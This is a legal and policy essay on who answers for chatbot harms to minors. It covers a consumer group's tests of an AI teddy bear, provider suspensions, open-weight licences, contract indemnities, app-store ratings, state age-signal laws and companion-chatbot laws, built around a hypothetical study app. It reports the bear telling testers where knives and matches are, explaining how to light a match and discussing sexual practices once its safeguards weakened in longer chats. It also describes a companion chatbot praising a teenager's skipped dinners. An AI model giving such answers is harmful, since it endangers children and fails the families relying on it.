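In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland*, its annual toy safety report. The toys included Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from FoloToy. The testers tried it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with a model from Mistral, a French provider. The bear told them where to find dangerous household objects such as knives and matches, and explained how to light a match. Its safeguards weakened in longer conversations, where it discussed sexual practices in detail.

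OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy paused sales and announced a safety review, and the bear returned to the market within weeks.

A suspension can clearly have a quick effect, but this case gives less reason for confidence in monitoring. OpenAI had supplied the model behind a toy bear for small children, and a consumer group found the problem by buying the bear and talking to it. The classifiers may have flagged something earlier without the public hearing about it. But the first known step was an outside test, and testers are much less likely to examine a small study app than a talking teddy bear.

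The tests also show how hard it is to separate the model from the product. The bear had problems with both companies' models, which suggests that FoloToy's own instructions and filters were a shared cause. It could equally mean that neither model was suitable for a toy without far stronger safeguards. Testing both models without a system prompt would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

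Kumma could run on a Mistral model, so it could keep working without access to OpenAI's. The bear's return to sale doesn't show which model it used afterwards, so the suspension's effect is unclear from that alone. If OpenAI restored access after a thorough repair, the threat of losing the model made the toy safer. If FoloToy moved to another provider, the suspension ended OpenAI's involvement, and children's safety then depended on FoloToy's repairs and the new provider's rules.

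Most app builders could also get around a suspension by moving to another provider, since switching models may take little more than changing a few lines of code and testing the result. After suspending a customer, OpenAI may share information about abusive content where this is reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm. This allows OpenAI to warn another provider but doesn't require it to, and the next provider has no contractual duty to ask why a new customer left its last one.

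### When the provider cannot switch the model off

An open-weight licence can contain rules much like those in a usage policy. In its rules for Llama 4, Meta prohibits content that promotes self-harm, including eating disorders, and asks builders to tell users about known dangers of their systems. If a builder breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the builder must then delete the model and stop using it.

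But the builder has to delete the model itself. Meta would have to learn of the breach from someone else, then go to court if the builder ignored its demand. A court could order the builder to stop or award damages, so the licence has some force against a company Meta can identify and find, but little against an anonymous one.

Other open-weight licences contain no usage rules. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, alter and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. A builder that used R1 to run the study app's companion would therefore not breach its licence from DeepSeek, whatever the chatbot told the teenager.

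Many builders run such models through a hosting company rather than on their own computers. The host has its own terms and can close an account, so it may be the only business in the chain that can in practice cut off a builder, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. Builders that run the models on their own computers have no host that could do this.

### The case against bans and blanket checks

OpenAI says it revises its rules partly to keep them from becoming too restrictive, and Anthropic says its policy balances useful applications against potential harms. In response to calls for stricter terms, they say that banning minors or checking everyone's age would stop good services as well as bad ones.

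Google's rule gives this reply some support. In *Will there be relaxation of Age requirement of Gemini api?*, a post on a Google developer forum, Mochio asked about building educational and school-utility apps for students aged 14 to 18. Someone replied that the goal was noble but that Google's terms required users to be 18 or older. In the tests of finished apps described earlier, products built for school were safer than companions and general assistants. A ban on every app that minors are likely to use stops honest builders from offering the safer kind too. Other builders may claim an adult audience and install no protections for children, because admitting that they need them would mean admitting a breach.

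Blanket age checks have a different drawback. If a provider required an age with every request, a tax adviser's chatbot would have to collect customers' birth dates before answering a question about receipts. Small builders would have to store more personal data, and some adults would refuse to provide it.

These are good arguments against treating all apps alike, but weak ones against asking each builder whether it expects users under 18 and what it does for them. OpenAI already reviews companies that resell access to its models and considers case-by-case exceptions to some of its bans, so it can run a review process when it thinks the risk deserves one. Asking builders of homework and companion apps a few questions would take far less work than going back to reviewing every app.

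The larger obstacle may be the provider's own interest. A provider that asks about minors and is told "yes" can no longer claim ignorance, which might count against it in a later lawsuit. Under the present terms, it can require safeguards in general language and collect fees without knowing whether a particular builder has installed them. Anthropic tells builders that they are best positioned to address the risks of their own products. That is often true, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic routinely checked that they had addressed those risks.

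### Who bears the loss under the contract

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Together, these clauses can move most of the cost of an injury from the provider to the builder, whichever of them a court finds liable.

Suppose the study app's builder paid its provider $24,000 in the year before the teenager went to hospital, and a court later awards the family $900,000 (both figures are invented).

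If the builder has to pay the award, it may try to recover the money by arguing that the model was defective. The provider's indemnity won't help, because OpenAI and Anthropic promise to cover customers against certain intellectual property claims, such as an allegation that the model copied someone's work, but not against injury claims. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend the promise to the model's answers, but still only for intellectual property.

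The builder could instead claim that the provider broke the contract, but the cap would limit its recovery to $24,000, less than 3% of the award. It might get nothing, because both companies supply the service largely "as is" and exclude many indirect losses. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply if the builder can prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, and they also apply the cap to negligence and product liability, as far as the law permits.

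If the court orders OpenAI to pay, OpenAI could ask the builder to reimburse the whole $900,000, because the cap does not apply to indemnities. OpenAI's terms require the builder to cover claims related to its app, to a breach of the agreement, or to "Customer Content", which means both what users type and what the model answers. The builder would also have to pay for OpenAI's legal defence. If the builder is a small company, OpenAI could recover only as much as the company can pay.

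Anthropic's version is somewhat narrower. The customer must cover claims related to inputs, or to use that violates the usage policy and certain other rules, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the contract. This obligation would still apply to the study app's builder, since the teenager's questions count as inputs and the encouraging answers probably violate the policy. But the builder could try to reduce what it owes by showing that Anthropic had broken a law. OpenAI's agreement has no such exclusion for OpenAI's own conduct, although an arbitrator might hesitate to make a builder pay for a fault that lay entirely in OpenAI's training.

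Providers can partly justify making builders liable for harm. A company that charges a fraction of a cent for a reply can't easily insure every possible use of it, and the builder knows more about who will read it. An indemnity also gives the builder a reason to be careful. These reasons are strongest for harms the builder could have prevented, such as those caused by instructing a companion chatbot never to lecture, and weak for harms caused by a flaw in the model that only the provider could have found or fixed.

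The terms are also less fixed than they may look to a small company. In the version for US government customers, OpenAI removed the customer's duty to cover OpenAI's losses and agreed that the cap on its liability would not apply to injury or death caused by its own negligence. Federal purchasing rules probably explain these changes, since a government agency can't freely promise to cover a supplier's losses. Even so, OpenAI evidently can sell access to its models on those terms, though a start-up building a study app has far less power than the government to negotiate them.

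If a builder and a provider disagree about who should bear the loss, OpenAI and Anthropic generally require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. An arbitrator might conclude from the replay evidence that the model caused most of the harm, but other builders and parents may never learn of that decision because arbitration awards are usually not public.

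Because the teenager signed neither contract, the liability cap between the two companies doesn't limit what the family can claim from either of them. But the family can't rely on the contract's protections either. OpenAI's agreement rules out third-party rights, so if the builder never sought a parent's consent, that parent can't sue for breach of the clause requiring it.

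## App-store rules and age signals

Apple's and Google's app stores have considerable power over chatbot apps. An app builder that loses access to its model can rent another, but it has few other ways to reach teenagers on their phones if a store removes its app. In the study-app case, the store also had the teenager's age band.

### What the stores ask of chatbot apps

On both Apple's and Google's app stores, an app's age rating comes mainly from a questionnaire the builder fills in. In 2025 Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and gave builders until January 31, 2026, to answer new questions, some about medical and wellness topics. It told builders to consider what an AI assistant or chatbot might produce when they estimate how often sensitive content appears. Google uses a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition, which converts one set of answers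 into ratings for different countries.

A questionnaire works better for a game with fixed content than for a chatbot. The study app's builder can only estimate how often its companion will discuss dieting, and has a commercial reason to guess low. Even an accurate rating might not have helped much, since the 15-year-old would have been allowed to use an app rated 13+.

Google's policy on AI-generated content requires chatbot apps to let users report offensive answers without leaving the app. The reports go to the builder, who may be at fault, and a teenager who likes a chatbot's harmful encouragement is unlikely to report it. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require filters and reporting tools for user-generated content, but a chatbot's answers don't fit neatly into that category. Since November 2025, the guidelines have also required apps to disclose when they share personal data with another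 company's AI and to get the user's permission first. That notice could at least alert a parent that a second company is involved.

Apple reviews apps before release and again when builders submit updates. But a system prompt usually sits on the builder's own servers, so the builder can change it without submitting an update. For example, reviewers could approve a cautious companion chatbot, and a week later the builder could instruct it never to lecture users. Either store can remove an app that breaks its rules or misstates its rating. Removal stops new downloads, but copies already on phones generally keep working for as long as the builder runs the service.

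### The age-signal laws

Five states have passed laws that require someone to send the user's age band to the app. They follow two designs.

California passed the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) in 2025 and amended it in September 2026 through AB 1856 (CalMatters, 2026). When someone sets up a device, the operating system must ask the account holder for the age or birth date of the device's main user. The act defines an account holder as an adult or a minor's parent, but it doesn't require proof of the age given. The app store must request the resulting age signal and pass it to any app builder that asks. The builder, which the act calls the developer, must request it when a user downloads and launches the app.

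Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama have passed app store accountability acts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* explains that in Texas, Utah and Louisiana, the store verifies the account holder's age, obtains a parent's consent for a minor, and sends the age band and consent information to the app. Texas requires a "commercially reasonable" method of verification, according to *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye.

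| State | Who establishes the age | What the app receives | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The account holder states it during device setup | Age band | January 1, 2027; by July 1, 2027, for devices already set up |
| Texas | The app store verifies it | Age band and consent information | Since May 28, 2026 |
| Utah | The app store verifies it | Age band and consent information | Mostly from May 6, 2027 |
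| Louisiana | The app store verifies it | Age band and consent information | July 1, 2027 |
| Alabama | The app store verifies it | Age category | January 1, 2027; by October 1, 2027, for older accounts |

California's age bands are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes the same bands in Texas and Utah.

The acts differ more in what a builder has to do with the information. Texas set no requirements for an app's default settings, according to JD Supra's *Alabama Becomes the Fourth State to Enact An App Store Accountability Act*. Utah requires builders to apply any safety features or defaults they have created for the user's age category. Louisiana requires this too, and also requires builders to consider age data they have collected themselves. A rule about applying existing features would require little of the study app's builder if the app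 had no teen mode.

#### The court challenges

Texas's act was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but two groups sued and a federal district court blocked it. Compliance Hub, a website for compliance staff, reports that the court thought the act probably violated the First Amendment because it restricted speech based on content and was not the least restrictive way to protect minors.

On May 28, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, let the act take effect during the appeal because it thought the state would probably show that the lower court had erred (Law360, *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, then asked the Supreme Court to block enforcement. The court declined on July 6 (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification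 law*, 2026). Texas can therefore enforce the act while the lawsuits continue, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether the act is constitutional.

Utah avoided a similar ruling by changing who could enforce its law. CCIA had asked a court to block the act before it took effect. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026), Utah then removed the state's power to enforce the act and left only private lawsuits, and the two sides agreed to end the case. A court can order state officials not to enforce a law, but stopping every parent who might sue is much harder. The amendment also delayed most of the act by a year and extended age verification to existing accounts. Louisiana also postponed its act by a year.

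### How a signal creates knowledge

Many legal duties towards minors apply only if a company has actual knowledge of the user's age, meaning that it knew the age, not merely that it should have known. A builder can avoid such duties by not asking users their age. California's act tries to prevent this by treating a developer that receives an age signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. The developer is also treated as having that knowledge when the user logs in to its website from the same device.

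The act does not specify how a developer should treat a 15-year-old. Kelley Drye points out that it leaves that to other laws. A California Legislature analysis gives the example of the state's privacy law, which restricts the sale of data about people under 16 only if the business knows their age. Federal law on children's privacy has a similar condition for some services used by children under 13.

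Three duties in SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, apply when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025). The operator must then say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. ZwillGen expects age signals to become one of the main ways to establish that knowledge.

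If the study app had requested the signal and learned that its user was between 13 and 15, all three duties would have applied, but none of them concerns food. The companion could have announced that it was AI, suggested a break, and kept praising skipped dinners without breaching any of them. The builder could still have used the signal to switch on teen-safety instructions. It would also have found it much harder to argue later that it had assumed the user was an adult on a diet.

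#### If the builder never asks

California's law requires the builder to request an age signal for new downloads starting January 1, 2027. If the teenager already had the app by then, and the builder had updated it since the start of 2026, the builder has until July 1, 2027, to request one.

After that, a builder that doesn't request the age signal risks a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. If the study app had 2,000 Californian users under 18 (an invented number), the maximum would be $5 million for negligent violations or $15 million for intentional ones, enough to close a small company. Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties, and the injured teenager's family would receive none of the money.

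The wording leaves a gap because it attributes knowledge of a user's age only to a developer that *receives* a signal. A builder that never asks for one violates the act but is not deemed to know the user's age. If the builder faces large claims under laws that require knowledge, risking the penalty for not asking could be cheaper. A court might well treat the refusal to ask as deliberate blindness, but the legislature could have closed the gap by attributing knowledge to any developer that was required to ask.

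#### If the signal is wrong

A teenager with a parent's old phone may still be using the parent's account, in which case the signal shows an age of 18 or over. California's act protects a developer from liability for a wrong signal if the developer makes a good-faith effort to comply. But the developer can't deliberately ignore its own "clear and convincing" information that the user's age is different. It must rely on that information instead of the signal, and the act treats it as knowing the age indicated.

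The act gives account details supplied by a parent as examples of such information but doesn't mention chatbot conversations. One remark about homework probably isn't enough, since adults study too, but a user who repeatedly writes that she is 15 is a harder case. ZwillGen advises companies to plan for chat histories that contain clear signs of age. A companion app holds far more of this evidence than a calculator app, so its builder has less excuse for relying on a wrong signal.

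### Why the signal may stop at the builder

Even if the store tells the builder the user's age, the model provider may never learn it. California's act doesn't require the builder to pass the signal on, and several of its provisions discourage doing so.

The act applies to developers of apps that a store offers. It excludes software components that consumers can't get from a store as stand-alone apps, so it very probably doesn't cover a rented model. The act also forbids anyone from requesting an age signal unless this act or another law requires it. OpenAI must request a signal for its own ChatGPT app but apparently may not request one for a teenager who reaches the same model through the study app.

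The builder may not share the signal with a third party for a purpose the act doesn't require. It could argue that telling the provider is necessary, because the act also requires developers to use the signal to comply with other laws. It could also argue that a provider processing text on its behalf is a contractor rather than a third party, a term the act doesn't define. Both arguments are reasonable, but a cautious lawyer might advise a small company to keep the signal to itself.

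The safest workaround is to send instructions instead of an age. The builder could keep the signal to itself and use it to choose between two system prompts, one of which tells the model to avoid calorie limits and encourage the user to seek help from trusted people. The provider might guess why, but it wouldn't receive the signal. This would probably provide much of the benefit of the protective prompt Mock and colleagues tested. However, they also told the model that the user was a teenager, so their result doesn't show how well the other instructions would work alone.

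If the builder sent the user's age, the provider could apply its rules on minors to that conversation. California's act wouldn't treat the provider as having actual knowledge of the age, because its actual-knowledge provision covers only app developers. But the provider would still know the age in the ordinary sense, and some providers may prefer not to know it.

### The dispute over a single checkpoint

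The strongest argument for checking age on the device or in the app store is that the alternatives are poor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2026), an analysis of AB 1856, reviews them. Children can easily lie when an app asks for a birth date. Identity documents are more reliable, but people would have to send them to dozens of companies, and many adolescents have none. Estimating age from faces or behaviour requires a great deal of data and works badly near the ages that matter most. With an age signal, a parent enters the age once and each app receives only an age band. The Reason Foundation's *Examining California's Digital Age Assurance Act* also supports the approach because it exposes less data and gives businesses more certainty, although it finds room for improvement.

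Privacy objections apply much more strongly to Texas's design than to California's, because Texas requires stores to verify every account holder, including adults, regardless of which apps they want. California's version collects less information but depends on people telling the truth. More reliable checks generally need more evidence of who someone is, so a state can't easily have both reliability and privacy.

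For chatbots, I would favour the weaker check if its main effect is to make answers more careful.

If a phone wrongly identifies an adult as a minor, the adult would lose little, perhaps a direct answer about calorie limits. Stronger proof of age is easier to justify when a law uses the signal to block an app altogether.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also objects to California's design. EFF argues that knowing a user is a minor could expose a developer to liability under other laws, and calls the result "a recipe for censorship". A builder worried about liability might remove lawful material or turn teenagers away, which Google's Gemini API terms already require. A 15-year-old could then lose a reliable source of information about eating disorders.

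The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, asked for developers to be allowed to have minors' downloads blocked instead of complying with the act. The committee replied that any company wishing to avoid the rules on minors could then shut minors out, taking the decision away from families. The final act contains no such exemption, but it doesn't stop a builder from rejecting under-18s after receiving an age signal.

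Texas gives parents a more direct role by requiring their permission for most downloads. In the study-app case, though, the store would have asked a parent to approve a homework helper. Unless the listing made the companion tab obvious, the parent could easily have agreed without knowing about it. Parents also give consent before any conversation with the app, so their decision can't take into account several weeks of questions about food.

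The web is the largest gap in app-store age checks. California's duty to request an age signal begins with a download, but a teenager can open many chatbots in a browser without downloading anything. An earlier draft of AB 1856 would have made browsers pass the signal to websites that other laws require to verify age. TechNet, an industry group, had objected to extending the act to online services, which have no uniform way to carry out such duties. The legislature eventually dropped the web provisions. Writing for EFF in *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*, Alajaji (2026) welcomed the decision and described the plan as a threat to speech, privacy and security.

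That decision protects open access to the web, but it also lets a builder easily avoid the checkpoint by offering the companion only on a website. The gap is smaller for a builder with both an app and a website, because what the builder learns from the app's signal can carry over to the website through the user's account.

Providing age signals does not make an app store responsible for what happens after the download. If a store or operating system provider tries in good faith to comply, California law shields it from liability for wrong signals and for what developers do with correct ones. State chatbot laws also often exclude app stores from their definition of an operator. This is fair for chatbot conversations, which the store never sees. It is less convincing for the listing and age rating, which the store publishes and can check by testing the app's companion chatbot.

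## Which company counts as the operator under US state chatbot laws

State chatbot laws put nearly all their duties on the "operator", so the wording of that definition can determine which company is responsible for harm to a child. A company outside the definition has no duties to the child under these laws, however much it contributed to the harm.

Some bills leave it unclear which company has which duties. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Testimony H.B. 952 (Chatbots)* (2026) that a Maryland bill seemed to use "developer", "operator", "chatbot provider" and "controller" interchangeably but defined only "operator". The bill stalled, but under it the study app's builder and its model provider could each have argued that a particular duty belonged to the other.

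The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts 16 enacted laws in 15 states. California has since added another, bringing the total to at least 17 laws in 15 states. Some are narrow, such as those that cover only chatbots offering therapy.

### Who makes a chatbot available

Most state definitions of an operator depend on the phrase "makes available". California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, passed in 2025 and defined the operator as whoever makes a "companion chatbot platform" available to people in California, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the follow-up bill. The governor signed the follow-up, also called Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps that definition but drops the word "platform".

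The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) covers anyone who "makes available or controls access to" a companion chatbot. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (S1297, 2026) defines an operator as a person who "makes available a conversational AI service to the public".

The study app's builder appears to fit all four definitions, because it offers the companion to the public under its own name. The provider can argue that it only makes a model available to another company, and the technology supports this. Under California's law, a companion chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. A hosted model normally retains nothing between messages, so it is the builder's stored history and persona that create the relationship. A family's lawyer could reply that every word the teenager read came from the provider's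 computers and that California has no exemption for model providers, but the provider probably has the better argument.

In Washington, the words "controls access" slightly strengthen the family's argument that the provider is an operator. A provider that suspends a builder can shut down the companion for every user, at least until the builder finds another model. But the provider controls the builder's access to a model, and the law refers to access to a chatbot. The law also requires regular notices to users, which only the company running the app can reliably display. "Controls access" might also cover an app store that can remove the app, since Washington's definition, unlike Idaho's, has no exclusion for stores.

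#### One deleted word, two opposite effects

The first version of the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025) covered anyone who "makes available, develops, or controls access to" a companion chatbot, so developing one would have been enough. The bill exempted underlying general-purpose models, except those that a company offered, configured or deployed as companions or that "behave as an AI companion". A provider whose model behaved like a companion inside someone else's app might therefore have lost the exemption.

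Legislators removed both the word "develops" and the exemption. The enacted law probably leaves the provider out, but doesn't expressly protect it.

The revisions also made the law stricter for operators by covering more types of chatbot, although it now covers fewer types of company. The first version applied only to chatbots that remembered earlier sessions, asked unprompted personal or emotional questions, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. The final version covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship.

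Idaho legislators deleted almost the same word, with the opposite effect. The bill originally required an operator to be someone who both "develops and makes available" a service, so a business that put a ready-made chatbot in its app could have argued that it was not an operator because it had developed nothing. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Amendment to S.B. No. 1297* (2026) removed "develops and", so making the service available is now enough.

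The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the requirement that an operator both develop the chatbot and offer it to the public. The study app's builder would probably qualify, because it designed the companion even though it rented the model. If a specialist firm had instead supplied the whole companion, including its persona, that firm would be the developer, but only the study app's company would have offered the chatbot to the public. Under a literal reading of the law, neither company would then be an operator.

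Colorado's bill began with the same two conditions. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the final act covers a company that develops a service and makes it publicly available, or one that only offers it.

### What an operator owes a minor

| | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 | Washington HB 2225 | Idaho S1297 |
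|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties towards minors | AI notice; break reminder every three hours; limits on sexual content | Risk assessment; limits on memory and time; measures against 14 kinds of output, including encouragement of disordered eating | AI notice every hour; limits on sexual content and manipulative engagement | AI notice; limits on sexual content and human-like claims; no rewards at unpredictable intervals |
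| When they apply | Operator knows the user is a minor | Operator finds out users' ages, or protects every user as a child | Operator knows the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Operator has actual knowledge or "reasonable certainty" |
| Public penalties | None of its own | Up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation; $15,000 if intentional | Through the state's Consumer Protection Act | $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000, or actual damages if greater |
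| Family's right to sue | Yes, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Yes, for actual damages | Depends on the Consumer Protection Act | No |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | July 1, 2027, for most duties | January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 |

Operators also owe some duties to users of every age. In Washington, an operator must have a protocol for detecting self-harm, "including eating disorders", and must take reasonable measures to prevent content that encourages it. The study app's builder couldn't avoid this duty by claiming not to know that the user was 15. The law's exemption for educational tools wouldn't help the builder either, because it doesn't cover tools that offer open-ended companionship.

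Oregon's SB 1546 requires operators to tell every user that the chatbot is AI and to remind minors every three hours to take a break, according to Gluck and Fryc. Its sponsor, Reynolds, a paediatrician, said on OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2026) that the bill grew partly out of what patients had described and partly out of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. The Oregon law became a reference point for bills in other states, several of which added exemptions it lacked.

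### The study app under California law

California's laws can easily cover a companion chatbot. Before SB 243 passed, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that "study buddy" chatbots on learning platforms could qualify if they supported students emotionally and kept up a continuing dialogue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that the law excludes customer-service bots, certain video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. The law has no exclusion for a companion offered as a tab in another app.

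Once SB 1119's main duties begin, the builder will have to take reasonable measures to stop the companion from encouraging a child to engage in disordered eating, praising the child excessively, or discouraging the child from taking health worries to a suitable adult. An instruction to be supportive and never lecture, with no filter for dieting, would be hard to describe as a reasonable measure. The builder could reply that it chose a reputable model and relied on the provider's safety training. In the invented replay results, however, adding the builder's own prompt raised the rate of harmful answers from 9% to 62%, which would undermine that defence.

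SB 1119 also sets default limits on a child's use that only a parent can change. Sessions are limited to one hour and daily use to two hours, notifications are off, and the companion can't carry earlier conversations into new ones. The memory limit might have interrupted several weeks of encouragement, but it could also have hidden the pattern from the model. The law partly addresses this by allowing an operator to use earlier information needed for the child's safety, so the builder could have a separate filter examine the history without giving the companion a long memory.

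If a breach of these duties harmed the teenager, the family could sue the builder for actual damages and legal fees. Any physical harm qualifies, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Public prosecutors could also seek penalties. If a violation affected all 2,000 Californian users under 18 assumed earlier, the penalties could be up to $10 million if it was negligent and $30 million if it was intentional.

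#### A builder that never asks for the age

A builder that never requests a signal violates California's age-signal law, but the law doesn't deem it to know that a user is a minor. Not knowing helps a builder much less under SB 1119. That bill requires an operator to either determine users' ages or give all users the protections meant for children, and the study app's builder did neither.

A builder that hasn't determined any user's age might still have a technical defence against the family. For most of the act, "operator" means only one "who allows child users once age has been determined", so the builder could argue that it never became that kind of operator. It would have violated the separate rule on determining age, but prosecutors can sue over that rule and families can't. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, since it would put a builder that ignored the rule in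 a better position than one that followed it. The legislature could have prevented the argument by letting families sue over the age rule too.

Read alone, SB 1119 also appears to leave known minors with fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. It deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors without a delayed start, so the deletion should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most new California laws. The replacement duties begin on July 1. The general duty to maintain a suicide and self-harm protocol continues throughout.

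#### Duties that depend on the provider

SB 1119 requires a risk assessment before an operator releases a new or substantially modified companion. An update counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes how the chatbot works or performs. When a builder uses another company's model, the provider can cause such a change by replacing one version with another. The builder must then test the new version before using it, but the act doesn't require the provider to give notice or share its test results. A large customer might obtain both by contract. A small study app probably has to run its own tests and may not have enough time.

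The audit requirement leaves a different gap. Operators must have an independent child-safety audit by January 1, 2029, or before first releasing a companion, whichever is later, and then every two years. Until 2032, however, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt. That would exempt the study app's builder. The provider might be large enough to need an audit, but it isn't the study app's operator. An audit could therefore cover the provider's own chatbot but not the study app, even if both used the same model.

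The exemption is understandable because an audit could cost a start-up more than it earns. But small builders are less likely to have their own safety staff, and a provider's audit wouldn't reveal what a customer had written in its system prompt.

The act preserves evidence in some cases by requiring an operator to keep the relevant records for at least three years if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The act doesn't define serious self-harm, so it is unclear whether extreme dieting counts. The duty also doesn't apply to a provider that isn't an operator, so that provider could still delete its logs after 30 days.

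### The study app under Idaho law

Idaho's act excludes a "feature within another software application" if that application "is not a conversational AI service". If an app offers both a companion and homework help, whether the builder has any duties under the act may therefore depend on whether the homework help makes the app a conversational AI service.

If the homework tab marks worksheets and displays worked solutions, the app as a whole probably doesn't "primarily" simulate conversation. The companion would then be a feature of an ordinary study app and fall outside the act. If students instead get homework help by chatting with an AI tutor, the app looks much more like a conversational AI service and the exemption probably doesn't apply, even though the danger to the 15-year-old is the same in both cases.

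The wording could also mean that the *feature* must not be a conversational AI service. That reading would protect the teenager, but a court would probably avoid it because it would make the exemption nearly pointless. A feature that wasn't such a service would fall outside the act anyway. Snapchat's My AI would seem to be exempt for the same reason as the companion tab, since Snapchat is mainly for messaging.

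The provider isn't the operator because it doesn't offer the study companion to the public. Its API would also fall within the act's exclusion for services designed mainly for developers. Under section 48-2105(3), the act creates no liability for a model's developer when the violating chatbot is "made available to the public by a third-party operator".

If the companion is exempt, the act covers neither company. The exemption removes the app builder, and the definition of operator already excludes the model provider. The shield for the model's developer doesn't cause this result, because an exempt companion can't violate the act.

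Even if the exemption failed, the encouraging answers might not break any rule. Idaho requires a protocol for suicidal ideation but doesn't mention eating disorders. Its rules for minors concern sexual content, rewards, disclosure, account tools and statements that could make the chatbot seem human. The last category includes statements that "simulate emotional dependence", which might cover some of what the companion wrote, but not its praise for skipping dinner.

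Those rules also apply only if the builder knows, or is reasonably certain, that the user is a minor. Idaho isn't among the five states with age-signal laws, so the builder could more easily remain uncertain of a user's age. A study app attracts teenagers, but Idaho has no equivalent of Washington's rule for chatbots directed to minors.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties. If each of 2,000 children counted as one violation, the act's limit would cut the possible penalties from $2 million to $500,000, unless actual damages were higher. The family can't sue under the act or use it "to support a private right of action under any other law". The family could still bring an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product, but it probably couldn't rely on a breach of the act to prove that claim.

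### Where the exemptions spread

Nebraska and Hawaii also enacted the shield for model developers, with some differences in the surrounding law.

| State | Operator | Shield for model developers | Exemption for a feature of another app |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Makes available | No | No |
| Washington | Makes available or controls access | No | No |
| Idaho | Makes available | Yes | Yes |
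| Nebraska | Makes available | Yes, with unclear wording | Yes |
| Hawaii | Develops and makes available | Yes | No |

The developer protection in the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) appears to contain a drafting mistake. It protects a model's developer when a third-party operator has built a system to provide a service "for such developer". The study app's builder offers the companion for its own business, so the provision, read literally, would not protect the model provider. The provider would still have its main defence, that it isn't an operator.

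Hawaii has no exemption for features, but its definition of a companion covers only chatbots that ask unprompted, emotion-based questions. The study companion would not be covered if it only answered what the teenager typed. Hawaii also bars private suits under its act and, as in Idaho, bars people from using the act to support a suit under another law.

The shield is reasonable when a provider has no control over the finished product, as when a builder downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals. It is harder to justify for a hosted model, which the provider can change or withdraw, but it applies just as fully there, even when poor training caused the violation.

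### Who shaped the wording

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with Oregon's new law. All six bills resembled Oregon's law, but they limited victims' ability to sue and added careful conditions on when a company had to treat a user as a minor. All the bills except Georgia's also exempted chatbots inside another service.

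Five of the six bills became law in some form, and Arizona's governor vetoed the sixth. Nebraska's bill appeared likely to die in committee, but legislators then added its contents to LB 525, which also covers farm data privacy, and the governor approved it in April.

The bills' wording suggests a common source. Idaho's bill originally shielded a model's developer from liability for violations by a system "developed by a third party to provide a conversational AI service". The Nebraska Legislature started with almost the same clause, and a federal bill from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), repeats Idaho's notice rule for minors nearly word for word. These matches are strong evidence of copying, but they don't show who wrote the original text.

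Transformer reported that Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and that its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026) lists a Google representative among those who testified in favour of the bill, and lists no opponents. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that the technology industry had contributed heavily to many state bills, and that some enacted laws would exempt most of the popular chatbots they were supposed to regulate.

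That criticism applies to assistants inside search engines, social networks and messaging apps, but less well to ChatGPT's own app, which OpenAI offers directly to the public and whose main purpose is conversation.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* recommends federal rules that resemble Idaho's, including disclaimers that chatbots aren't sentient, bans on gamified rewards, and procedures for questions about self-harm. This overlap is weaker evidence of Google's influence than the company's testimony is, because many child-safety groups would support the same measures.

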